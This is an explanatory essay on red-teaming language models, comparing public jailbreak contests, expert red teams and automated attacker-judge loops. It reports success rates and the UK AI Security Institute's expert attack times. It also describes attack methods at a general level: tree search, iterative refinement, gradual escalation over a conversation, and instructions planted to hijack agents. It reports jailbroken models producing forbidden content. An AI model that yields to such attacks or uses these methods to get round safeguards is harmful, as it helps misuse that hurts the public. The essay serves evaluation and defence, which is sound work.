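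The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With a single try, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten tries most models did so on nearly 100%. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, so a developer could reuse them to test the next model.

Dziemian and colleagues report on the successor, a three-week contest in late 2025 devoted to indirect attacks, with $40,000 in prizes. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants saw the whole conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked companies to switch off any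 extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat these rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in real use.

For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes should have levelled off if the crowd had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. Some successes reused the same idea. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

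Developers now regularly draw test material from these contests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes using the crowd's attacks to evaluate a newer model. Gray Swan had repeated the contest five times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, and followed it with a public bounty for attacks on agents in software that companies deploy. The bounty should be somewhat less artificial than the earlier rounds.

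### More capable models are not reliably safer

The contests also produce enough attacks on enough models to test whether smarter models are harder to break, which a small team can't do. The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well it withstood attacks from the spring 2025 contest. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

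The late-2025 contest had a similar result. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack. With only 13 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, but the true link could also be fairly strong. Comparisons between individual models are more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude family, though, the larger models resisted attacks better. A buyer who assumes that the most capable model is the best protected will sometimes be wrong.

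### Who joins in

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. Several interviewees were research scientists or software engineers, but the group also included an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

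Most interviewees said they did it out of curiosity and for fun, and some were worried about the harm that language models could do. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, reports that none expressed a wish to hurt anyone or profit from an attack. Some spent hours on red teaming in a state they compared to a trance. They shared prompts on Twitter, Reddit and Discord and built on each other's discoveries. Inie and colleagues compiled 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews, which supports the claim about variety. Inie told Dolan that traditional security experts had very little advantage in this new field, which supports the claim that talent turns up in unexpected places.

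The interviewees' apparent lack of malice is weaker evidence. People who post their jailbreaks in public and then agree to a recorded interview are unlikely to include many criminals, and any who do have criminal plans have good reason not to mention them. The study describes the group that crowd tests draw volunteers from, but it can't show how closely that group resembles offenders, who may care about one dull, profitable task and have no interest in jailbreaking for its own sake.

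Inie also said that anyone with a computer and a decent command of written language can hack any language model, which may have been close to the truth in early 2023. The 183 active entrants in Anthropic's bounty met that description and were probably more skilled than most people, but none found a universal jailbreak in two months.

### A few people do most of the work

In the late-2025 contest, the 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, while everyone else averaged between two and three. Four of the five most widely applicable families of attack each came from a single person.

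The leaders' share of the successes equaled their share of the attempts, so they seem to have succeeded more mostly because they tried more, not because they were much better per attempt. Talent shows more clearly in the widely applicable attacks and in Anthropic's demonstration, where four of 339 people finished.

Contests are useful even to a company that would rather hire those few people directly, because somebody has to find them first, and the next contest may bring different ones to the top. Inie and colleagues note that a few prolific jailbreakers became a public resource for developers, who urgently needed red teamers of their own. Casual entrants contribute little directly, but next year's leaders may be among them. The concentration also means that "464 people tested this system" overstates how much independent effort went into it, and the practical number is nearer 50.

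### What prizes, fixed targets and permission do

Contestants work towards whatever earns the prize. In Anthropic's first bounty, the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some entrants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write replies so long that they matched items on the grading checklist by volume alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of their system. Entrants also had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half the required detail, so stronger attacks may have gone undiscovered.

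For later rounds, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and shifted money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones. It also gave entrants old questions and checklists to practise with. These changes probably improved the reports, but they make the versions of the defence harder to compare, because entrants attacked the first two under the old rules and the last two under the new ones.

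The size of the reward affects who takes part. In the first bounty, Anthropic paid $95,000, almost $3,000 of it for answering surveys. The rest comes to about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours, and entrants bore most of the risk of earning nothing. A good security specialist can earn more elsewhere. Some people may have joined for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues left out accounts whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, because the users might have been using the free access for ordinary work.

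A fixed list of questions makes results comparable but narrows the search. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The bounty did pay for partial success, though this wasn't in the headline. At the half-detail standard, only four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A company could therefore make its safeguard look much stronger or weaker by changing the list, so Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

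Contest entrants also have permission to attack the system. None of these contests compared people with and without permission, so its effects can only be inferred. It probably attracts law-abiding people who would never otherwise ask a chatbot about nerve agents, and lets them keep trying openly after failed attempts. Entrants in Anthropic's demonstration averaged nearly 900 interactions each. On a live service with account bans, someone who triggered the classifiers that persistently would soon lose access. A contest can therefore show how well a classifier withstands repeated attacks, but it gives almost no information about how well bans deter people.

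### Whether a crowd can judge harm

Critics of crowd testing point out that most entrants can't tell a working recipe for a weapon from confident nonsense. Research on human raters gives these critics some support. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to train models. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average scores by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They warn that when raters have no settled view, their ratings can depend on surface wording or the order of presentation.

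The data concern annotators' value judgments, not chemistry or contests. Technical answers are probably harder to judge in one respect, because an untrained rater has little but the wording to go on. A fluent, well-organised answer with a fatal error could easily look more dangerous than a terse, correct one.

This is a good reason not to let a crowd decide which answers are harmful, but a much weaker objection to letting a crowd attack, because the organisers can have someone else judge the results. In the spring 2025 contest, an automated judge ruled first and experts from the government institutes heard appeals. In nearly all of the late-2025 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and establishing that an agent sent a file to the wrong address, for example, doesn't require an expert.

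Weapons questions are harder to judge in this way. Anthropic's checklists came from the answers of a model without safeguards, so a high score means the jailbreak recovered much of that model's answer. If the model was wrong about the chemistry, the checklist would be wrong too, and an entrant could win $15,000 for a recipe that doesn't work.

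## The case for expert red teams

A company that fears a single catastrophic misuse has to think about the most capable attacker it will face, who may have little in common with the average one. Suppose that 1,000 people try to use a chatbot for petty fraud and the safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten succeed, and society can absorb the losses. The same 99% would not be good enough if those people were trying to make a contagious pathogen, because ten of them would still get the help they needed. Supporters of expert red teams therefore want to know whether the most capable attacker can get past the safeguards and how much work it takes.

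Supporters of expert red teams also expect attackers to adapt. A determined person looks at a refusal, works out what triggered it and tries something else. In GAO's covert test, the prewritten messages failed but the improvised ones worked. A safeguard that stops every attack on a fixed list may therefore still fail against someone who studies it.

Tests by unskilled people can also make a safeguard seem stronger than it is. If an untrained person breaks a safeguard in ten minutes, it is inadequate, but if that person fails, the safeguard may be strong or the tester may have lacked the skill to break it. A strong team's failure is more informative, because less skilled attackers will probably fail too, although specialists can overlook things that an ordinary user would try first.

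### Assuming that the attacker knows the system

The argument is much older than chatbots. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Designs leak through theft, defectors and patient probing, and a designer who relies on secrecy may not find out about the leak.

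Li, Han and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Some of their attacks need access to a model's internal workings, which chatbot users don't have. They included these attacks because a defence meant for critical applications should face stronger threats in testing than in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a similar policy. Much of the company's internal red-teaming used the model's private reasoning and the confidential rules behind its safeguards.

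The rule fits chatbots imperfectly. A cipher's users can keep its key secret and replace it, but a chatbot's safeguards have no equivalent, so anyone who learns of a jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it. Some safeguards also work better when outsiders can't see them, because an attacker who doesn't know which classifier blocked a message has to guess what to change. Tests with informed attackers remove that protection, so they tend to underestimate how long an outsider would need. Supporters consider an underestimate safer than an overestimate.

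### Scale AI's red teamers

By 2024 several research groups had published defences that automated attacks could rarely break. Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI thought these attacks were unrealistic because each was a single message, whereas people hold conversations with chatbots.

The researchers tested four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content. LAT trains the model to behave well while that activity is being disturbed, and DERTA teaches it to stop partway through a harmful answer. The researchers added no separate monitoring models.

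Most of the red teamers had attacked at least three leading language models before those models were released. They worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set that covers subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. One person had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window. If that person got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked the successes that reviewers had approved and rejected between 6% and 12% of them, depending on the defence.

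The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. The combined figure in the table counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | Success rate of red teamers | Combined success rate of automated attacks | Average time for a successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
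| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%, in its developers' own tests | 16.5 minutes |

The automated tests were misleading about how good each defence was and which was better. CYGNET looked stronger than RR in those tests, but the red teamers broke it more often. A company choosing between the two by their automated scores would have picked the one that was easier for people to break.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates directly. Only the red teamers could hold a conversation, while two of the programs used the model's internal workings, which the red teamers never saw. The red teamers also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. CYGNET's figures are even less comparable, because its developers may have used different settings.

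The study is also weaker evidence for expertise than it first appears. About 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one message, so much of the testers' advantage may have come from conversation rather than skill. The researchers left out Crescendo, an automated attack that also uses several messages, because its code was not yet public. No untrained people took part either, so we don't know how they would have done in the same chat window. One tactic that worked on all four defences was asking directly, so professional testers evidently do try the obvious, unlike most of the self-rated experts in *Don't Listen To Me*.

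In a separate experiment, the researchers used a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the model, then asked the red teamers to recover the answers to 43 questions. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. The researchers lifted the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The red teamers recovered 11 more answers than the six automated attacks combined, but their success rate was lower than against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs knowledge of the field to extract highly technical information. If so, a red team for biological misuse needs people who understand biology as well as people who can jailbreak a model.

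The specific success rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the defences were research prototypes on a small model and companies have since added several layers of monitoring to far larger models.

### Why testers count hours

Success rates are of little use for comparing systems when every system fails. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as answers from a similar model without safeguards. By success rate alone, a system whose developer had spent a year on its defences would look little better than one whose developer had done almost nothing. The institute therefore compares systems by how much expert time it took to jailbreak each one.

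The institute's best-known comparison involves two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts searched each system for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first, because a publicly known attack still worked, and more than seven hours for the second, for which they had to invent a new attack. The institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

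The two times measure somewhat different work, because the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. If that person had needed five hours, the two systems might have been about equally hard to break from scratch, and the improvement would mostly be in blocking attacks that were already public. That would still be a gain, since someone attacking the second system could no longer look up a working method.

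Luck also affects how long a search takes. In a simple model, experts have the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. A single seven-hour search would then be consistent with an average of about two hours to more than 130, using a 90% interval. Chance is less likely to explain the whole gap between the two systems. If they were equally hard to jailbreak, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only about one in 40 such pairs. But the institute chose this pair to illustrate progress, which makes a large gap more likely.

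Davies, who presented the same figures, called attack time a "pretty rough" metric and said his team was working on better ones. Each time developers strengthened their defences, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. As testers improve, they need less time to break a system of the same strength, so the recorded hours may understate how much the defences have improved. The hours may still give a fair picture of the risk if real attackers are improving too.

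### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other harms

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies by type of harm and by company. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The team needed about half an hour for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others.

The UK AI Security Institute points to where a company chooses to use its strongest defences, as well as how much effort it puts in. A monitoring model built to catch biological misuse may not catch misuse in other subjects. Some subjects are also easier to guard because they have fewer legitimate uses, so a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Even within a guarded subject, the institute found that a model answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

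Expert red teams broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the time they needed for the least protected commercial systems. Developers also can't fix newly discovered weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

A report that experts needed seven hours to break a chatbot may therefore apply only to questions about biology. A fraudster using the same chatbot may face only safeguards that experts can break in ten minutes. According to Davies, this is one reason a model can look robust in its system card while people on Twitter quickly post harmful output from it. GAO's findings are also compatible with the institute's, because GAO's investigators asked about bombs and the electrical grid, while the institute's longest times were for biology.

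### Outside experts in the 2026 system cards

In April 2026, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

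Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harms other than biological misuse. OpenAI may have given cybersecurity the kind of protection that companies first built for biology. The comparison is loose because Davies did not name the model or the harms behind his figure.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. The institute could not check the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the system, and the institute never established how long the released version would take to break.

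Other outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. With sustained effort, they got the model itself to produce answers it should have refused, but a separate monitoring model caught the important cases. The safeguards in the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that testers had found and verified in these biology and cybersecurity campaigns. OpenAI had therefore fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but these results don't show how long the same experts would have needed to find new ones.

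OpenAI brought in four private red-teaming organisations to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, using a combination of human expertise and automated testing. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the work. The second condition excludes tricks that get past a refusal but leave the model too confused to be useful. None of the four found a qualifying jailbreak.

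This looks much better than the result for GPT-5.5, but the two are hard to compare. The testers were different, and OpenAI did not say how many hours the four organisations spent. A week without a qualifying jailbreak would be much weaker evidence than six months without one. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had more inside information, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. OpenAI says it introduced measures against these jailbreaks. It also expects that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

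Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 with its own red team, the UK AI Security Institute, a public bounty and other outside testers. In its June 2026 system card, the company concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It later classified the reported jailbreaks as minor, which is consistent with that conclusion only if one accepts the company's view of which behaviour the safeguards were meant to block.

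Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists four proposed criteria: how much capability a jailbreak provides, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. The hours experts spend finding a jailbreak are mainly evidence about the last criterion. A jailbreak found in ten minutes may provide far less capability than one that takes a month to find.

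### What a small team can miss

An expert red team may have only a few members, often with similar training. Critics can point out that such a group shares blind spots and is less likely than a crowd to stumble on an odd fault, such as the installation error found in Anthropic's first bounty.

One person is enough to prove that a jailbreak exists, so a successful attack by a small red team is as convincing as one by a large crowd. The team's size matters a great deal when it finds nothing, and readers then need to know who searched and for how long.

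Experts also found a universal jailbreak for a version of Anthropic's classifiers on which a larger group found none in 569,000 bounty attempts. The experts had automated tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skill, but it does show that a large number of attempts can't replace a careful search.

Anthropic argues that experts become more useful the longer they work with a developer. In its experience with the US and UK government institutes, single evaluations were valuable, but continued collaboration let the testers learn the system well enough to find more complex flaws. But familiarity could narrow what a team thinks to try, which is a reason to bring in new people occasionally.

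### Inside information and no bans

Expert testers often receive help that criminals would not get. For its tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. The testers could also read the monitoring models' reasoning. Anthropic showed government testers the scores its classifiers gave each message. A tester can use these scores to see whether a new wording is closer to succeeding, while an ordinary attacker usually learns only whether the message got through.

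Supporters reply that a test may last weeks while a real attacker can work for years. Inside information lets scarce experts find in days what an outsider might find through long trial and error. Anthropic says such information helped testers concentrate on the most promising areas. This is a good reason to give testers access, but that access makes the recorded hours harder to interpret. Six hours of work with classifier scores isn't comparable to six hours without them, so anyone who publishes an attack time should state what the testers could see.

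OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and enforcement during the institute's tests so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a jailbreak that works only with a safeguard switched off is weak evidence about the complete product. Bans are an important part of OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra. The company expects that someone trying to cause serious biological harm would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow that person down. Like contest entrants, testers who are exempt from bans can't show how much delay bans cause.

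A skilled attacker would plausibly open new accounts, but each one takes time and creates another chance of detection. The penalty time that Clymer and colleagues propose would account for some of this added time and risk. Without such an adjustment, expert hours are better evidence about classifiers and trained refusals than about the whole set of safeguards.

### Novices and attackers with narrower aims

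Few people who want to misuse a chatbot have the skills of the UK AI Security Institute's team. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. This is very likely right, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. "Far longer" could mean a month, or that most novices would never succeed. Expert tests can't show which is true, and the difference matters for estimating risk.

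Supporters of expert red teams reply that the average novice is the wrong person to plan for when a single success could be catastrophic. Novices also don't need to invent a method if they can obtain one from someone more skilled. Both points are reasonable for biological weapons but weaker for common crimes, where total harm depends on how many people succeed.

Expert tests can also make misuse look harder than it is. The institute's teams look for universal jailbreaks, which many attackers don't need. Someone who wants one fraudulent letter or one attack plan can use a trick that works only for that request, or may find that the model complies without any trick. GAO's investigators didn't have to show that their methods worked beyond the scenario they were testing. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is most relevant to a long project that requires many forbidden answers, such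 as making a biological weapon, and it may greatly overstate the time needed to get a single answer.

The choice of harms raises a similar problem. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the queries. Governments and companies concentrate expert testing on biology and cybersecurity, where the worst outcomes are most severe. That is a reasonable way to use a small number of specialists, but a company that publishes only those results has shown little about its safeguards against fraud, harassment or stalking, which far more people are likely to attempt.

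### When a jailbroken answer is not dangerous

A successful jailbreak may still provide little help, since the institute cautions that a model can comply without giving a correct or usable answer. The finding that jailbroken answers are nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's addresses only part of this concern. It shows that the jailbreak does little damage to the model's ability, but if the unguarded model would make a fatal mistake in a laboratory procedure, the jailbroken model may make it too.

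One of the main practical advantages of an expert red team is that specialists can judge a model's answers better than a crowd can. OpenAI says the institute's biological safeguards team combines expertise in attacking AI and in biosecurity. Such a team can recognise an answer that sounds impressive but would fail. It is less able to judge whether a beginner could use a correct answer, because specialists fill in missing steps without noticing. The institute has run separate studies with novices to examine this.

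## The case for automated attacks

Human red-teaming is slow. Scale AI's testers had up to 30 minutes for each harmful request. In 2026, software tried 7,826 requests on each of three Claude models, using at least two kinds of attack. At 30 minutes each, one person would need about two years of full-time work to try that many on a single model.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) sets out the usual argument for automation. Manual testing takes skilled people, planning and time, and testers can be inconsistent and overlook some kinds of attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model can be well defended in one subject and weak in another, so coverage matters, and a program can try every subject.

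A company that revises its safeguards several times, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, can also use software to run the same attacks on each version overnight.

Offenders can also use automated attack programs. They can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and have it write the attacks, so they need little jailbreaking skill of their own. A company that relies only on human testers may miss attacks that offenders can already carry out.

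### How one model attacks another

Most of these programs use language models in three roles. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and the judge scores how fully the reply fulfills the forbidden request. The attacker then uses the reply and score to write another message. Suppose the goal is a letter that tricks pensioners out of their savings. The first message gets a refusal, which scores 1 out of 10. The second presents the request differently and gets a vague outline, which scores 4, so the attacker builds on that change. The loop stops when a reply scores high enough or the budget runs out.

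Automated attacks differ in how they search for a message that works. Iterative refinement repeatedly revises a single message, while tree search writes several versions at each step, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Some programs escalate gradually over a conversation, and others send a single persuasive message and ignore the reply. Reinforcement learning, a more expensive method, also uses the scores to retrain the attacker, so the attacker improves over repeated attempts.

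### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The choice of attacker makes a large difference. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and tested them as attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. They used four attack programs and 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. They counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and kept the best program's result for each pair. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

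More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. Success declined gradually as the target's score approached the attacker's, then fell steeply once the target was ahead. To describe this with a formula, the researchers converted each score and success rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their median curve is:

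log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

An attacker with the same score as its target has a gap of zero, so the formula predicts success on about 31% of requests.

Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well people will do against stronger models, assuming a human red teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. By the formula, this person would succeed on about 11% of requests to a target that scores 95%, and about 2% if the target scores 98%.

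No people took part in the experiment, so the forecast extrapolates from programs to humans. It uses a test of academic knowledge as a proxy for jailbreaking skill. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in technical subjects, which suggests that persuasion matters. The forecast also assumes that an attacker never improves, but people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, as the researchers acknowledge, and they can get help from newer models. Finally, the forecast leaves out four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their capability scores would suggest, probably because of stricter safety training.

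The forecast is compatible with the institute's success against GPT-5.5 in April 2026, because it covers up to 25 attempts per request and an expert can make many more in six hours. It is harder to reconcile with the contests run by Gray Swan and the institute, where a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it withstood attack. This may be because the curve flattens when the attacker is much stronger than the target. If the best contestants still outmatched every model at this task, differences in capability between the models would have had little effect on the results.

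A deployed model's safeguards become easier to break as new open-weight models appear, unless the developer strengthens them. Testers are also adopting stronger models. In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (2026) that the networking company Cisco would use one of the strongest available models in its testing product.

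### Thousands of requests to three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied automated attacks to far more requests. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. Its 7,826 harmful requests range from ransomware and violence to copyright infringement and bad medical advice. The attacker was an open-weight model that does not refuse requests, and it received only the text of the target's replies.

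| Kind of attack | Success against Opus 4.8 | Success against Fable 5 | Success against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (covered only some of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

For tree search and refinement, each attempt is a whole search that may involve many messages. Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Prewritten messages had similarly failed in GAO's test.

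About half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, and Franco concludes that longer searches add little. The attacks were cheap compared with human testing, but Franco still gave up on iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 after the project's credit ran out.

The averages combine very different subjects. Attempts to get Opus 4.8 to develop exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time, but none succeeded with either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded. The rates for each subject are more useful than the overall rate, in which a request to infringe a trademark counts as much as a request for ransomware.

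The newest model, Fable 5.1, was also the easiest to persuade with a single message, but Franco used a different attacker for it, and the results of Panfilov and colleagues show how much the choice of attacker can matter. Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain everything, because tree searches on child-safety requests succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%). Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but measuring the difference would require testing Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

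Fable 5 also returned no text in 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts. Tree searches that got an answer succeeded at nearly the same rate against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search to its declining to engage. An empty response prevents misuse as well as a refusal does, though. The success rate among answered attempts matters more as a warning of what could happen if Anthropic made the model more willing to answer.

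An automated judge guided each search, and Franco then had a panel of other models check every apparent success. The original panel had three judges, but one approved at least 99% of what it saw, so a single vote in effect decided the outcome. The revised study uses five judges from different companies and requires four to agree. The strictest of the five judged 20% of the apparent successes harmful, while the most lenient judged 66.5% harmful. The combined success rate of tree search and persuasion against Opus 4.8 would be 10.4% if one vote were enough and 1.4% if all five judges had to agree.

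Franco warns that, with millions of interactions a day, such rates mean a steady stream of harmful output. But the rates are for harmful requests made by an attack program, and most interactions are neither harmful nor automated. The study also left out monitoring and other product safeguards, which Franco expects would lower the rates.

### Who wrote Cisco's conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published for Cisco in May, reported that attacks on 15 models succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. In July, The Next Web covered these results under the headline *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The range covers every subject in the test, including murder, branded content and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so it isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

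Conley and Chang don't say whether people or software wrote the attackers' messages, but it was very probably software. Cisco describes the test as an extension of earlier work on eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). In that work, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attackers' side of each conversation and judged the result. Both tests used the same five conversational strategies, and the earlier test's 96 harmful goals are close to the later test's roughly 97 conversations per model. If Cisco still used GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2026, a newer attacking model would probably have succeeded more often.

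Attacks made through conversations succeeded least often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, at 7.9%, and most often against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, at 88.3%. Switching reasoning on cut Grok's rate to 43.5%. Against GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% with conversations. Conley and Chang conclude that tests with single messages can't predict how a model will withstand a persistent attacker.

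That conclusion is reasonable, but the two sets of attacks differed in more than length. Nova Lite's rate was 35 percentage points lower in conversation than with single messages. The option of continuing can't have made the attacks weaker, because an attacker who can hold a conversation can also send one message and stop. The researchers had chosen the single messages partly for their high success rates, which may explain some of the difference.

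The test covered models without the extra safeguards of a finished product. Cisco also sells tools for finding and blocking such attacks. In the earlier study, Chang and colleagues caution that their automated judge produces both false positives and false negatives, and that a rerun may give different results. Models' replies vary even when software repeats the procedure exactly.

### People and software on the same targets

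In early comparisons, such as the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, people outperformed automated attacks, though the programs in those tests could send only single messages. By 2025 the best models used as attackers performed about as well as experienced human red teamers, according to work by Kritz and colleagues that Panfilov and colleagues cite.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They chose and adapted an attack for each defence and gave it a large computing budget. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

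One of the defences, Circuit Breakers, uses the method that Li and colleagues tested under the name RR. Their six automated attacks together succeeded on only 8.3% of the requests against it, whereas an attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning succeeded every time. The two studies may have used different settings, but the difference is so large that surviving one automated attack is weak evidence that a defence will survive the next. Experts selected and tuned the attack software, so they deserve some of the credit.

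Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 entrants. In 29 scenarios, people and a search program tried to hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in material it would read. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

This compares a single run of the program with a crowd of up to several hundred people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program did better than the other two people. It was about as successful as a strong contestant, though far behind the crowd. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved its result. All 29 scenarios involved indirect attacks, so they are weaker evidence about users who want to misuse an agent themselves.

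Automated attacks have had more successes since then. In 2026 one beat classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. OpenAI's own automated searches, which used inside information, also succeeded against GPT-6 Astra where outside experts had not.

In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the tools available at the time. The tools have improved since, and some of these testers may have changed their minds.

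### What automated attacks miss

A program tends to try what its designers and training data suggest. The search program in the contest by Nasr and colleagues used many codes, languages, formats and disguises, but the researchers noticed no strategy that was new to them. Panfilov and colleagues add that some effective human strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages, did not emerge on their own from automated attacks. By contrast, some novices in *Don't Listen To Me* invented a type of pretext that the researchers had not seen. People also bring odd but natural wording from their own lives. Software, however, can find effective strings of text that no person would think to type.

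Automated conversations are also short. Franco's tree searches had at most three steps, and conversations in Cisco's 2025 test averaged five to ten turns. A patient offender might return for weeks, ask mostly innocent questions and combine the answers elsewhere. A program could imitate this, but its judge would have to detect when many individually harmless replies are dangerous together. Even people find this difficult if they review replies one at a time, as OpenAI did after GAO's test.

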